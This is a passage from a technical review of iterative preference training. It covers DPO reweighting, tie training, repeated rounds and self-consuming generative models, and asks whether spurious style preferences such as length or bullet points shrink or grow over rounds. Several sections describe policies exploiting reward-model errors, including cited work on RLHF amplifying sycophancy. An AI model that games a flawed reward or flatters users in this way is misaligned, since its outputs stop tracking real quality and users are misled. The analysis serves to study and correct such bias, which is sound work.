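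Balancing is the simplest of these. Suppose, for illustration, that the longer answer won 60 of 100 pairs and that the two answers always differ by one unit of length. With equal weights, winners are longer by $(60-40)/100=0.2$ units on average. Giving each of the 40 pairs that the longer answer lost a weight of 1.5 brings both groups to a total weight of 60. The average length difference is then zero, and the first step of training no longer changes the policy's weight on length.

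Leakage, through which length takes credit for content that varies with it, can survive the balancing. Suppose that the longer winners lead by 0.7 on content, the shorter winners lead by only 0.2, and content differences have an average square of 1 in both groups. After balancing, winners lead by 0.45 on content, and the average product of the two differences is $(0.7-0.2)/2=0.25$. The length weight is therefore

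$$\tilde\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{0-0.25\times0.45}{1-0.25^2}\approx-0.12\times\frac{2}{\beta}$$

Before balancing, the length weight was only $+0.03$ times $2/\beta$. When two equally good answers differ by a unit of length, the longer one had a 52 per cent chance of winning before the correction and has a 44 per cent chance after it. Most of the 60–40 split arose because longer answers were better. Reweighting by about 1.09 instead of 1.5 would have made the length weight zero, but nobody could calculate that number without measuring content. A developer who can measure content has a safer option, which is to close both routes by balancing long and short winners separately among pairs with similar content differences.

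Positive weights can't help when the style difference points the same way in every pair. This was true of Yamamoto and Kawahara's data, and dropping the pairs that agreed on the facts would have left the same style difference in the rest. Their method, style-debiased DPO, therefore gives the reversed pairs a weight of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs in which the model's answer was wrong. If two answers in five are wrong, the weight is 2/3, and the style differences sum to $2\times1-3\times\tfrac23=0$. This cancellation requires the style difference to be the same in every pair, and their proof covers only the start of training. Once the margins differ between pairs, the pairs no longer contribute equally to the gradient.

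### Training on ties

Tie training adds style-only pairs, or *ties*, to the ordinary ones, with a coin flip deciding which answer training treats as the winner. Random labels can teach something because the logistic loss penalises a contradicted preference more than it rewards a confirmed one. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss on a tie with margin $m$ is

$$\ell(m)=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

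which is lowest at $m=0$, where the policy has no preference. If $d$ is the difference in spurious features between the two answers, Moya and colleagues show that the gradient is zero for the core weights and

$$\nabla_{\theta_s}\ell=\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\,d$$

for the spurious weights. A tie with a margin of 2 pushes with 76 per cent of the maximum force, and a tie with a margin of 0.24 pushes with 12 per cent. A tie with zero margin teaches nothing, because the policy already treats the two answers as equal and the pushes from the two labels cancel. (A single coin flip still nudges the policy one way or the other, but these nudges average out over many ties.)

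The effect on the two-feature calculation is easy to work out. Ties have no average style difference and no content difference, so they leave $\mu$ and the content–length entry of $\Sigma$ alone. They only enlarge the entry for squared length differences. Take the earlier example in which the judge favours length, where $\mu_c=0.5$, $\mu_s=0.3$ and $\rho=0.4$, and add one tie for every ordinary pair, with the same spread of length differences:

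$$\tilde\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{0.3-0.4\times0.5}{(1+1)-0.4^2}\approx0.05\times\frac{2}{\beta}$$

The length weight was 0.12 without ties, and three ties per pair would reduce it to 0.03. Ties shrink the weight toward zero whether it is positive or negative, so in this approximation they can't overshoot as balancing can, and they have no effect if the weight is already zero. But no finite number of ties removes the weight entirely while the ordinary pairs still push it away from zero.

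A tie's effect depends on its margin, so a developer with a large pool of ties can save computation by training only on the most useful ones. Selective Tie Learning first trains a policy on the ordinary pairs and uses it to score every tie in the pool. It then trains a new policy, starting from the original model, on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. The full score multiplies how strongly a tie pushes the policy by a measure of the push's direction. Some ties score below zero because pushing against one stylistic habit can strengthen another once DPO has readjusted the other weights. A version that needs less computation ranks ties only by the size of their margin.

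Moya and colleagues tested both versions on their hotel and emoji tasks, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 5,000 ordinary comparisons and a pool of 2,000 ties. In the training data, better hotels usually had more attractive irrelevant details, and safe answers usually had more emojis. The table shows results for the version that needs fewer resources. Accuracy is measured on new pairs in which style is unrelated to quality, and "energy" means counterfactual energy.

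| Ties added | Hotels: accuracy | Hotels: energy | Emojis: accuracy | Emojis: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 27.38 | 71.1% | 20.69 |
| 500 chosen at random | 85.7% | 5.12 | 77.5% | 5.15 |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.9% | 1.38 | 81.3% | 2.05 |
| All 2,000 | 95.8% | 0.48 | 84.0% | 0.70 |

Tie training works well here, and choosing by margin gets most of the benefit from a quarter of the pool. A single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, gave similar results. But the conditions were favorable, because the experimenters had added the spurious feature themselves and could remove it without changing anything else. Padding in a real answer is harder to remove this way.

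Even so, the correction was incomplete on the emoji task. With all 2,000 ties, the policy was right on 92.6 per cent of pairs when emojis favoured the safe answer, as they had in training, 84.0 per cent when they were uninformative, and 75.5 per cent when they favoured the unsafe answer. A policy that ignored emojis would have had about the same accuracy in all three cases.

### The argument for another round

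If one reweighted round removes only part of the model's reliance on style, a second could remove some of the rest.

Samples from the new policy can also show the developer habits that weren't visible in the old data. Developers can't build ties for a habit they don't know about, and Moya and colleagues leave unknown spurious features as an open problem. Suppose a developer corrects the bicycle-chain policy for length, and its answers then get shorter but nearly all begin by praising the question. The developer can now delete the praise from a batch of answers and use the results as ties.

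Weights and scores also go out of date as the policy changes. Training on one tie shrinks the margin on similar ties, so further training on a tie that ranked near the top at the start may have little effect by halfway through. Moya and colleagues' proof for their ranking holds only while the ties carry a small total weight. In style-debiased DPO, the weight depends on how often the model is wrong. About a third of the model's answers disagreed with the reference on the facts, which gives a weight of about one half. If a later policy were wrong a fifth of the time, the correct weight would be one quarter, and the old weight would overcorrect. Recomputing the weights and scores each round keeps the correction matched to the current policy.

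A simple recursion shows what this argument promises. Let $s(t)$ be the spurious reliance after $t$ rounds. Each round removes a share $c$ of it, and the judge's labels add a new amount $b$:

$$s(t+1)=(1-c)\,s(t)+b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s(t)=\frac{b}{c}+(1-c)^t\Big(s(0)-\frac{b}{c}\Big)$$

The table starts from $s(0)=1$ and uses $c=0.5$, with illustrative values of $b$.

| Rounds completed | Reliance with $b=0.1$ | Reliance with $b=0.6$ |
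|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.175 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| Limit $b/c$ | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The correction is equally strong in both columns. Reliance on style falls when the judge adds less than the correction removes ($b<c\,s(0)$), and otherwise it rises. It approaches $b/c$ wherever it started, so repeating the round can bring a policy close to that limit but not below it. Going lower requires a less biased judge or a stronger correction.

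The tie gradient partly supports the assumption of a constant share $c$. When margins are small, the gradient is proportional to the margin, so a fixed amount of training removes a roughly fixed fraction of the policy's reliance on style. But the gradient levels off at large margins, so a policy that relies heavily on style loses a smaller fraction of that reliance per round. The recursion also assumes that reliance carries over in the weights, which is true if each round continues training the same policy but not if the policy is reset.

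### When every answer has the same style

The main objection to this argument is that $c$ may not stay at 0.5, because each round's correction depends on what its pairs contain. Suppose that after two rounds every answer about the bicycle chain is a bulleted list of about 140 words. The two answers in a self-sampled pair now have the same style, so $\Delta\phi_s$ is close to zero and the pair has almost no effect on the policy's weight on length or bullets. The judge has to choose on content, as the hopeful view predicts, but the policy still writes a bulleted list every time, which is a symptom of strong reliance on style.

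*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that self-sampled pairs do vary less in length. The length gap between winner and loser, as a fraction of the longer answer, averaged 0.465 in UltraFeedback, a public data set with answers from many models. With new answers to the same prompts sampled from a single model, the average was 0.296 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.224 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These figures describe one batch of samples from each starting model, so they don't show whether the gap keeps shrinking over rounds.

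The recursion would stall if style differences between samples shrank each round. Suppose they halve. In the log-linear approximation, the correction $c$ and the bias $b$ that a judge with fixed tastes adds both scale with the square of these differences, so each falls to a quarter of its previous value. Starting from 1 with $c=0.5$ and $b=0.1$, reliance goes to 0.6, then 0.55, then 0.54, and stays close to that. With constant $c$ and $b$, it would have reached 0.3 after the same three rounds. The samples would still look more and more alike, which a developer could easily mistake for success.

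Further rounds dilute the policy's hidden reliance on style. If the length weight stays at 0.12 while new pairs raise the content weight from 0.45 to 0.90, the relative influence of length halves, so better content outweighs length in more comparisons. But the policy still prefers the longer of two equally good answers as strongly as before.

Developers can restore the missing contrast by asking the policy for answers in several styles, keeping pairs from earlier rounds, or building ties by editing. However, if they use ties and also replace the reference policy with the latest one, every margin resets to zero. The ties can then resist new reliance as it builds up during the round, but they don't reduce reliance from earlier rounds. In the recursion, $c$ is zero, and reliance grows each round by whatever bias the ties don't prevent. Keeping the original model as the reference for the ties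 avoids this.

Reset training, which restarts from the original model and uses only the newest pairs, fails differently. If the two answers in each pair are equally long, the length weight stays at its starting value. The new policy therefore loses the habit of writing long answers, and its answers vary in length again. A judge that favours length can then teach the same habit in the next round.

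### Experiments that recompute margins and weights

If the policy's own margins decide which pairs count, repeating the rule could also reinforce the reliance on style it is supposed to correct. A large margin on a tie is always a mistake, since the answers are equally good. On an ordinary pair, a large margin may mean that the winner is clearly better or that it has a style the policy already scores highly. The policy in the earlier example has weights of 0.45 on content and 0.12 on length. Suppose two winners each lead by one unit on content, but one is a unit longer than its loser and the other is a unit shorter. Their margins are $0.90+0.24=1.14$ and $0.90-0.24=0.66$. A rule that keeps large margins will favor the pair with the longer winner, though the difference in quality is the same in both pairs.

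*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless proposes such a rule as a remedy for spurious correlations. The method starts with one ordinary round of DPO. In every later round, it recomputes the margins on the original pairs and keeps the pairs with the largest margins. It also samples several answers to each prompt from the latest policy, pairs the answer with the highest implicit reward against the one with the lowest, and again keeps those with the largest margins. The latest policy then becomes the reference. The method uses no outside judge after the initial data.

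They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback with four ways of choosing pairs, then measured how much of the variation in the model's implicit rewards could be explained by length. Selection by margin gave the weakest relationship with length of the four, and its relationship with GPT-4's quality scores was as strong as any. Training on all the pairs gave an equally strong relationship with GPT-4's scores but a stronger one with length. Selection by GPT-4's scores did not reduce the relationship with length.

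This is evidence against the worry about large margins, at least for one small model. Ko and colleagues explain the result by arguing that networks learn the main features of their data before spurious ones, so a policy is most confident where the true preference is clear. That explanation fails if a style feature is easier to learn than quality, as word count may well be. The experiment also compares ways of selecting pairs, not successive rounds, and correlation with length is a loose measure of spurious reliance.

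Pan and colleagues' Pre-DPO trains a policy in the usual way, then trains the original model again on the same pairs with that policy as the reference. DPO weights each pair by the factor $1-\sigma(m)$ in its gradient, which normally starts at one half for every pair because the policy and the reference are identical at first. If a pair's margin was $m_1$ after the first pass and $\beta$ stays the same, it starts the second pass with a margin of $-m_1$ against the new reference and a weight of $\sigma(m_1)$. The two pairs in the example above would start with weights of 0.76 and 0.66, so the longer winner again counts for more.

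| Starting model | Length before training | Length after DPO | Length after Pre-DPO | Length-controlled win rate, DPO | Length-controlled win rate, Pre-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 1,012 | 2,042 | 2,061 | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1,956 | 2,026 | 2,095 | 36.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 892 | 1,778 | 1,790 | 24.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2,020 | 2,270 | 2,322 | 52.2% | 53.3% |

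The second pass improved the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval for all four models. For the two Llama models, Pan and colleagues also tried two epochs of ordinary DPO, which used the same amount of computation. Pre-DPO did better, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. Answers grew by 1 to 3 per cent in the second pass, after the first pass had roughly doubled the length of the base models' answers. If reliance on style had compounded strongly, answers would probably have grown more. But the table gives no evidence that the second pass removed any of the length added by the first.

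Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, recompute weights in order to find wrong labels. Each pair gets a reliability $q$ between 0 and 1, and the method replaces $\sigma(m)$ in the DPO loss with

$$q\,\sigma(m)+(1-q)\,\sigma(-m)$$

With $q=1$, this is ordinary DPO. With $q=0.5$, the expression is always one half, so the pair has no effect on training. With $q=0$, training reverses the label. After each pass, the method updates each pair's reliability $q$ from the policy's margin. Pairs that the policy ranks the same way as the label keep $q=1$. For the other pairs, $q$ falls further the more strongly the policy favors the response the label rejects.

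They tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, after randomly reversing 10 to 30 per cent of the labels. A reward model compared the resulting policies with one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels, also for two epochs. Reliability-weighted policies won 53 to 55 per cent of these comparisons at every level of noise, while the win rate of ordinary DPO trained on the altered labels fell from 46 to 35 per cent as noise increased. The second epoch also made the method better at finding errors. Between 17 and 42 per cent of the labels it flagged after one epoch were wrong, depending on the amount of noise, compared with 24 to 50 per cent after two. This is direct evidence that recomputed weights can improve as the policy does.

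Random errors are easier to handle than those of a judge that favours length, which pull the policy in a consistent direction. Luo and colleagues simulated such consistent errors by tying them to a feature unrelated to the true preference. They then measured the angle between the preference direction that each method learned and the true one. The angle was 0.591 for ordinary DPO, 0.566 for the reliability-weighted method and 0.153 for training on fully correct labels, so reweighting closed only about 6 per cent of the gap between ordinary DPO and training on correct labels.

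The paper also describes how the method can fail completely. If the errors follow a consistent pattern, the initial policy learns the pattern, so its predictions match the wrong labels and those labels keep their full weight. Further passes then stay near the same wrong answer. The paper's theory covers a fixed number of passes and does not show that each pass improves the direction. Its upper bound on the error more than triples with every pass, although a loose bound can grow without the error itself growing.

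These three sets of results cover the correlation with length under different selection rules, average answer lengths after two passes, and win rates and flagged labels under random noise. None of them measures spurious reliance after each round, so they do not test the recursion's central claim that the preference between style-only pairs shrinks from one round to the next.

The closest measurement comes from a side experiment in *Selective Tie Learning*. Moya and colleagues took a policy they had trained on ordinary pairs and trained it further on the same pairs plus ties, keeping the original model as the reference. They did not sample new answers, so this was a second pass over fixed data, not a full round. With all 2,000 ties, accuracy on hotels whose irrelevant details were uninformative rose from 73.4 to 86.9 per cent, but the energy on style-only pairs also rose, from 27.38 to 32.75.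 The emoji task showed the same pattern, with energy rising from 20.69 to 24.65. The second pass may have enlarged all the margins, but those for content more, so that style decided fewer comparisons even though the preference for it grew in absolute terms.

Restarting from the original model with the same ties gave an energy of 0.48 on hotels and 0.70 on emojis, and higher accuracy. With only 100 ties, chosen by margin, continuing from the earlier policy gave higher accuracy than restarting. On hotels whose irrelevant details pointed the wrong way, continuing reached 67.3 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent for restarting. Moya and colleagues suggest that many ties change the objective so much that the earlier policy becomes a poor place to start, but they did not test this.

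## When does theory predict that repetition will shrink or enlarge a spurious preference?

Experiments have not yet shown whether a policy's preference for style shrinks from one round to the next. Theorists have derived different answers for different idealised procedures. Repetition enlarges the preference when a fixed reward overvalues a feature, but it can remove the preference entirely when a classifier trains on its own guesses.

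### What several exact rounds add up to

Suppose that every round reaches the optimum of its objective and that the latest policy $\pi_t$ becomes the reference for the next round. For each prompt, the next policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_t\big]$$

The exact solution stated earlier becomes $\hat\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z_t(x)$. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\hat\pi/\pi_t)+\beta\log Z_t$, and putting this into the objective turns it into

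$$\beta\log Z_t(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi\big]$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\hat\pi$. The best next policy is therefore $\hat\pi$ itself. Applying the same step $T$ times gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_T(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

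As in the two-round case, $T$ rounds at penalty $\beta$ produce the same policy as a single round at the smaller penalty $\beta/T$, so five rounds at $\beta=0.1$ are equivalent to one round at 0.02. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove the same identity for training on rewards that a program can check, in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. According to *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), training with a fixed reference optimises reward minus a penalty, while training with a reference that moves every round optimises reward alone, and the penalty only limits the size of each step.

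### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of a policy's answers about the bicycle chain are bulleted lists. All the answers are equally good, but the reward for a list is $0.5\beta$ too high. The odds of a list start at $0.2/0.8=0.25$, and each round of continued training multiplies them by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65. The share of lists rises to 29 per cent after one round and 75 per cent after five. With reset training and the original policy as the reference, the share is still 29 per cent after the fifth round.

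The reward might also improve between rounds. If its error halves each time, the errors add up to $(0.5+0.25+0.125+\dots)\beta=\beta$. With continued training, the odds then approach $0.25e\approx0.68$, a share of 40 per cent. Later rounds add less, but they never remove what earlier rounds added. A perfectly accurate reward would leave the share unchanged. Only a reward that penalises lists can lower it, and undoing five rounds of $+0.5\beta$ requires penalties that total $2.5\beta$.

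*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) describes an update that penalises distance from both the original and the latest policy. With a fixed reward in place of the paper's estimate of an answer's value, it becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)^{a}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-a}\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $a$ is the weight on the original. Each round keeps only a share $1-a$ of the change that earlier rounds made to the log-odds, so old errors fade. The residual-reliance recursion has the same form, with $a$ in the place of $c$. The table gives the share of lists after five rounds, using $a=0.5$ for the blend.

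| Reference policy | Error stays at $0.5\beta$ | Error halves every round |
|---|---|---|
| Latest policy (continued) | 75% | 40% |
| Equal blend of original and latest | 40% | 23% |
| Original policy (reset) | 29% | 21% |

The cost of blending or resetting is that improvements in content fade in the same way, unless the reward keeps teaching them.

A share that levels off can also be misleading, because the spurious preference may still be growing. Under continued training with a constant error, the log-odds grow by 0.5 every round, but the share rises by 12 points between the second and third rounds, by only 10 between the fourth and fifth, and eventually by almost nothing.

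### When the feature's best examples matter more than its average

The example gave every list the same reward. When rewards vary, a single exact round makes a feature more common if and only if the feature has a positive covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting policy's answers (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*). For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, this means that the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among answers that have it than among those that don't.

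Because the exponential gives so much more weight to high rewards, a feature can have a lower average reward and still spread. Under the rule for $T$ rounds, it can also shrink in the first round and grow in later ones. Suppose that one list in ten earns a reward of $2\beta$ and the rest earn 0, while every plain answer earns $0.7\beta$. Lists earn less on average, and one round cuts their share from 20 to 17 per cent. But the few top-scoring lists gain share each round, so a second round with the same reward raises the share of lists to 28 per cent, and after five rounds it is 94 per cent.

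The growth is spurious if those lists score well because of a quirk of the reward model, but not if they really are the best answers. Either way, a developer who sees a stylistic habit decline in the first round can't assume that more of the same training will reduce it further.

### Rare answers and finite samples

The exact update never reduces an answer's probability to zero, so in principle a corrected reward can reverse any habit. Actual training, however, uses only a sample of answers. After 20 continued rounds in the worked example, only about one answer in 5,500 would be plain. If a developer then fixed the reward and sampled eight answers per prompt, only about one prompt in 700 would produce a plain answer. The other prompts would not help the model unlearn the habit, because they would have no plain answer to compare with the rest.

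The same effect is one of the better arguments for repetition. Shu and colleagues compare two ways of drawing a fixed number of samples: taking them all from the original policy, or taking them in batches and improving the policy with an exact round between batches. If good answers are rare but possible and earn clearly higher rewards, the batches are more likely to contain one, because every round makes good answers more common. Neither method can find an answer that the original policy never gives. Repetition therefore makes whatever the reward favours easier to sample, whether that is correct advice or bullet points.

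The derivation assumes that the reward's errors are fixed, but the policy's answers can change them if the developer retrains the reward model on those answers. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that standard training does not account for this effect. Training pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overvalues, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error instead of correcting it. When that happens, the error grows over time, so neither column of the table applies.

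### A theorem in which self-training removes the spurious feature

The most encouraging result is about classifiers, not preference training. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, studied a classifier that learns from labelled *source* data and must then work on unlabelled *target* data. Each example has signal features $x_1$, which determine its label of $+1$ or $-1$, and spurious features $x_2$. The spurious features correlate with the label in the source data, but in the target data they are Gaussian noise with mean zero, independent of both the label and the signal. In one experiment, the signal is the shape of a handwritten digit and the spurious feature is its colour.

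The classifier computes a score $w_1^\top x_1+w_2^\top x_2$ and predicts its sign. Self-training then continues on the target data by *entropy minimisation*, which adjusts the weights to make the predictions more confident. Chen and colleagues use the loss $e^{-|\text{score}|}$ and rescale the weight vector to length 1 after every step. They show that this is equivalent to a form of pseudo-labelling in which the classifier labels each example with its current prediction, takes one training step toward those labels and then relabels the examples.

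Nothing in this procedure identifies $x_2$ as spurious, yet the weight on it can fall to zero. To see why, let $\mu=w_1^\top x_1$ be the signal's contribution to the score. Since $x_2$ is independent of the signal, its contribution $z$ is pure noise with some standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average loss is

$$L(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\big[e^{-|\mu+z|}\big]$$

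When $\mu$ is far from zero, the loss curve is convex over almost all the scores that the noise produces. A random reduction in the score then raises the loss more than an equal increase lowers it, so noise raises the average loss. For $\mu=3$, increasing $\sigma$ from 0 to 1 raises the loss from 0.050 to 0.081. When $\mu=0$, noise can only move the score away from zero, and the same increase in $\sigma$ lowers the loss from 1 to 0.52. Examples with a strong signal therefore push $w_2$ down, while examples with a weak signal push it up.

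Self-training is guaranteed to shrink the weight on the spurious features under two groups of assumptions, one about the signal and one about the starting classifier. The signal must form well-separated clusters, so that some classifier could ignore $x_2$ and still be confident about nearly every example. Each cluster must also have a single peak and be neither too wide nor too narrow. The starting classifier must be reasonably accurate on the target data, its weights on the signal must have at least half the length of its full weight vector, and the noise must contribute only a little to its output. Under these assumptions, the weight on the spurious features falls below any chosen $\epsilon$ after a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. If the signal is a single number with a Gaussian distribution for each label, self-training converges to the best possible classifier.

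### How the same procedure can make things worse

In one of Chen and colleagues' two examples of failure, the classifier ignores the signal, so $w_1=0$. Every score is then noise, and the classifier can become more confident only by increasing the weight on the spurious feature.

The other shows that a low average loss at the start is not enough. Suppose the signal makes most examples extremely clear but leaves a small minority near zero. At $\mu=3$, it takes about 15 clear examples to outweigh one at zero, judging by the effect of raising $\sigma$ from 0 to 1. At $\mu=10$, it takes about 16,000, because the loss on clear examples is so close to zero that noise hardly affects it. The uncertain minority then makes $w_2$ grow. The assumptions about the shape of the clusters exclude this case by requiring enough examples between the two extremes.

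In their 2020 experiments with small image networks, a slightly stronger spurious correlation in the source data reversed the effect of self-training. When colour matched the digit's class 95 per cent of the time, self-training raised accuracy on randomly coloured digits from 82 to 91 per cent. When colour matched 97 per cent of the time, self-training lowered accuracy from 72 to 67 per cent.

### Why the theorem does not cover self-sampled pairs

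A preference pair can serve as an example, with the differences between its two answers as the features and which answer is better as the label. But several of the assumptions then fail.

The most obvious problem with applying the theorem to preference training is the source of the labels. The theorem's classifier receives no outside labels after its first stage, but in preference training a judge labels new pairs in every round. If the judge favours bullets, the labels correlate with bullets, and training on them directly pushes the policy to put more weight on style, however accurate it already is. The theorem also requires style and content to be independent, but they may vary together in the policy's own answers.

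Separation fails even without a biased judge. Both answers in a self-sampled pair are independent draws from one policy, so they tend to be close in quality. If quality varies continuously, the difference between two such draws is most concentrated at zero. If answers are either right or wrong and 70 per cent are right, then $0.7^2+0.3^2=58$ per cent of pairs tie in correctness, and no share of right answers can bring that proportion below half. Near-ties are the examples on which self-training increases the spurious weight. A developer could discard them, but would need a measure of quality that does not depend on style.

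The theorem also assumes that the target data stay the same and that their spurious features keep varying, whereas a policy's samples change with every round. The downward push on $w_2$ is proportional to $\Sigma_2w_2$, where $\Sigma_2$ describes how much the spurious features vary, so the push fades as the answers converge on one style, as DPO's correction does.

Finally, rescaling fixes the total weight on the signal and the spurious features, so one weight can grow only if the other shrinks. DPO does not fix the total, so the weights on content and style can grow together. The setting closest to the theorem's is a policy that judges its own pairs, but the guarantees for self-rewarding models rest on different assumptions.

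### Models that retrain on selected outputs

Another body of theory concerns generative models that learn to imitate their own selected outputs, which resembles preference training without the losing answers. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) is motivated by image services that show a user four pictures and keep the one the user picks. In the paper's setup, a person sees $K$ outputs and picks one, choosing each with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. The next model learns the distribution of the picked outputs.

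As $K$ grows, the new distribution approaches $p_t(y)\,e^{r(y)}$, rescaled to sum to one, so $t$ rounds of selection have the same effect as one round of RLHF with $\beta=1/t$. Selection from small groups changes the distribution less. In the worked example with $\beta=1$, if a judge chooses between two answers at a time, the share of lists rises from 20 to 24 per cent in one round instead of 29, and to 45 per cent in five rounds instead of 75.

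Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises by at least $\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$ per round, where $r_*$ is the highest available reward, so it keeps rising as long as the outputs differ in reward. If the first model gives the top-scoring outputs some probability, repeated rounds converge to the first model's distribution restricted to those outputs. A feature that doesn't affect the reward stays as common as it originally was among them. But if bullets raise the reward even slightly, and the best answers can be written with or without them, every answer in the limit has bullets.

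Reaching the limit can take many rounds, however. In the exact update, an error of $0.5\beta$ raises the share of lists from 20 to 99 per cent in 12 rounds, and an error of $0.05\beta$ takes 120. Most of the preference-training procedures described earlier ran for between two and 15 rounds, so the size of the error matters more for them than the limit does.

Repeated retraining can amplify a feature even when the reward is not explicitly based on it. In a 2024 experiment, Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator on pictures that a classifier recognised with high confidence. The reward was not designed to favour any type of object, but the classifier was more confident about some types than others. The proportions of the ten object types became increasingly unequal over the rounds.

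### Mistaken judges, several judges and changing tastes

Later results relax the assumption of one fixed judge. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) let some users choose by a wrong reward. If the exponentials of the wrong and true rewards covary positively across the model's current outputs, the average true reward still rises. If they covary negatively, the rise is no longer guaranteed. A judge that prefers length may meet the positive-covariance condition while longer answers still tend to be better, so quality and padding can increase together.

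A second judge can counteract the first judge's bias towards a feature only by disliking that feature; indifference is not enough. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2025) studies a loop in which a model's owner selects outputs and the public then selects among those the owner releases. If the owner and the public share some favourite outputs, only those survive. Suppose the owner wants correct advice in any layout, while the public wants correct advice in bullets. Their shared favourites are correct bulleted lists, so the public's taste in layout prevails.

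Falahati and colleagues find that when the owner and the public share no favourite outputs, the owner determines which outputs survive and the public chooses among those. This result depends on how they model the loop. If both selections reweighted the same distribution in turn, their rewards would add, and the outputs with the highest total reward would survive.

Users' tastes may also adapt to what the model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this as a drift in preferences toward the average features of the output. If training uses only selected outputs, any single type of output can then come to dominate, provided it has a large enough early lead in both the model and the users' preferences. In the paper's experiment, aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent of an image generator's output to more than 95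 per cent within 20 rounds when users initially preferred aeroplanes. When users initially preferred cats, the output shifted toward cats. A fixed reward determines which outputs come to dominate, but when preferences adapt, chance differences in the first few rounds can also determine this.

### What fresh data changes

A developer can mix selected outputs with data from a source that the loop doesn't influence, such as human writing or stored samples from the original model. If a fraction $\eta$ of the training data consists of selected outputs, the update becomes

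$$p_{t+1}(y)=(1-\eta)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+\eta\,p_t(y)\,H_t(y)$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the distribution of the fresh data and $H_t(y)$ is the factor by which selection changes the probability of output $y$. In the worked example, suppose that 20 per cent of the fresh answers are lists and that selection multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{0.5}$. With half fresh data, the share of lists settles at about 32 per cent. With a tenth, it settles at about 80 per cent. Without any, it approaches 100 per cent.

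So fresh data limit a bias but don't remove it, because the judge still favours lists in every round. They do keep plain answers available for a corrected judge to choose. If half the data are fresh, at least 40 per cent of the next model's answers will be plain. When Ferbach and colleagues tested a mixture of two-thirds real images and one-third selected ones, the object types stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

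Wei and colleagues prove that enough fresh data lead to a single end state regardless of the starting point, even when users' tastes adapt. Their proof requires almost all the data to be fresh, and the limit on selected outputs depends on $\tau$, which measures how sharply users choose. At $\tau=0.5$, selected outputs may make up no more than about 2.5 per cent of the data. At $\tau=5$, the value in their main experiments, the limit is about one part in ten billion. The generator nevertheless stayed balanced with 10 per cent selected outputs, whichever type of image users preferred at first. The theorem does not cover this experiment, but the result suggests that its condition, though sufficient, is far from necessary.

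The content of the fresh data matters as well as the amount. Another test aimed to keep each of four types of image above 8 per cent when users initially preferred aeroplanes. This failed when half the data were real images balanced across types, with the four types at 5.9 to 7.7 per cent after 20 rounds. It succeeded with only a third when Wei and colleagues calculated which types to include, and the four types ended at 8.4 to 11.3 per cent. By analogy, a developer worried about bullet points would do better to add good answers without them than a random sample of old answers. Each setting was run only once, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

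Fresh data offer only limited protection. Wei and Zhang find that adding real data does not restore their guarantee when the wrong reward conflicts with the true one. Another model's outputs also cannot replace data from an independent source. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), two image generators trained on each other's outputs as well as on selected data. When they depended heavily on each other, neither produced high-reward images in the end, and selection had little effect.

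### The conditions that decide the direction

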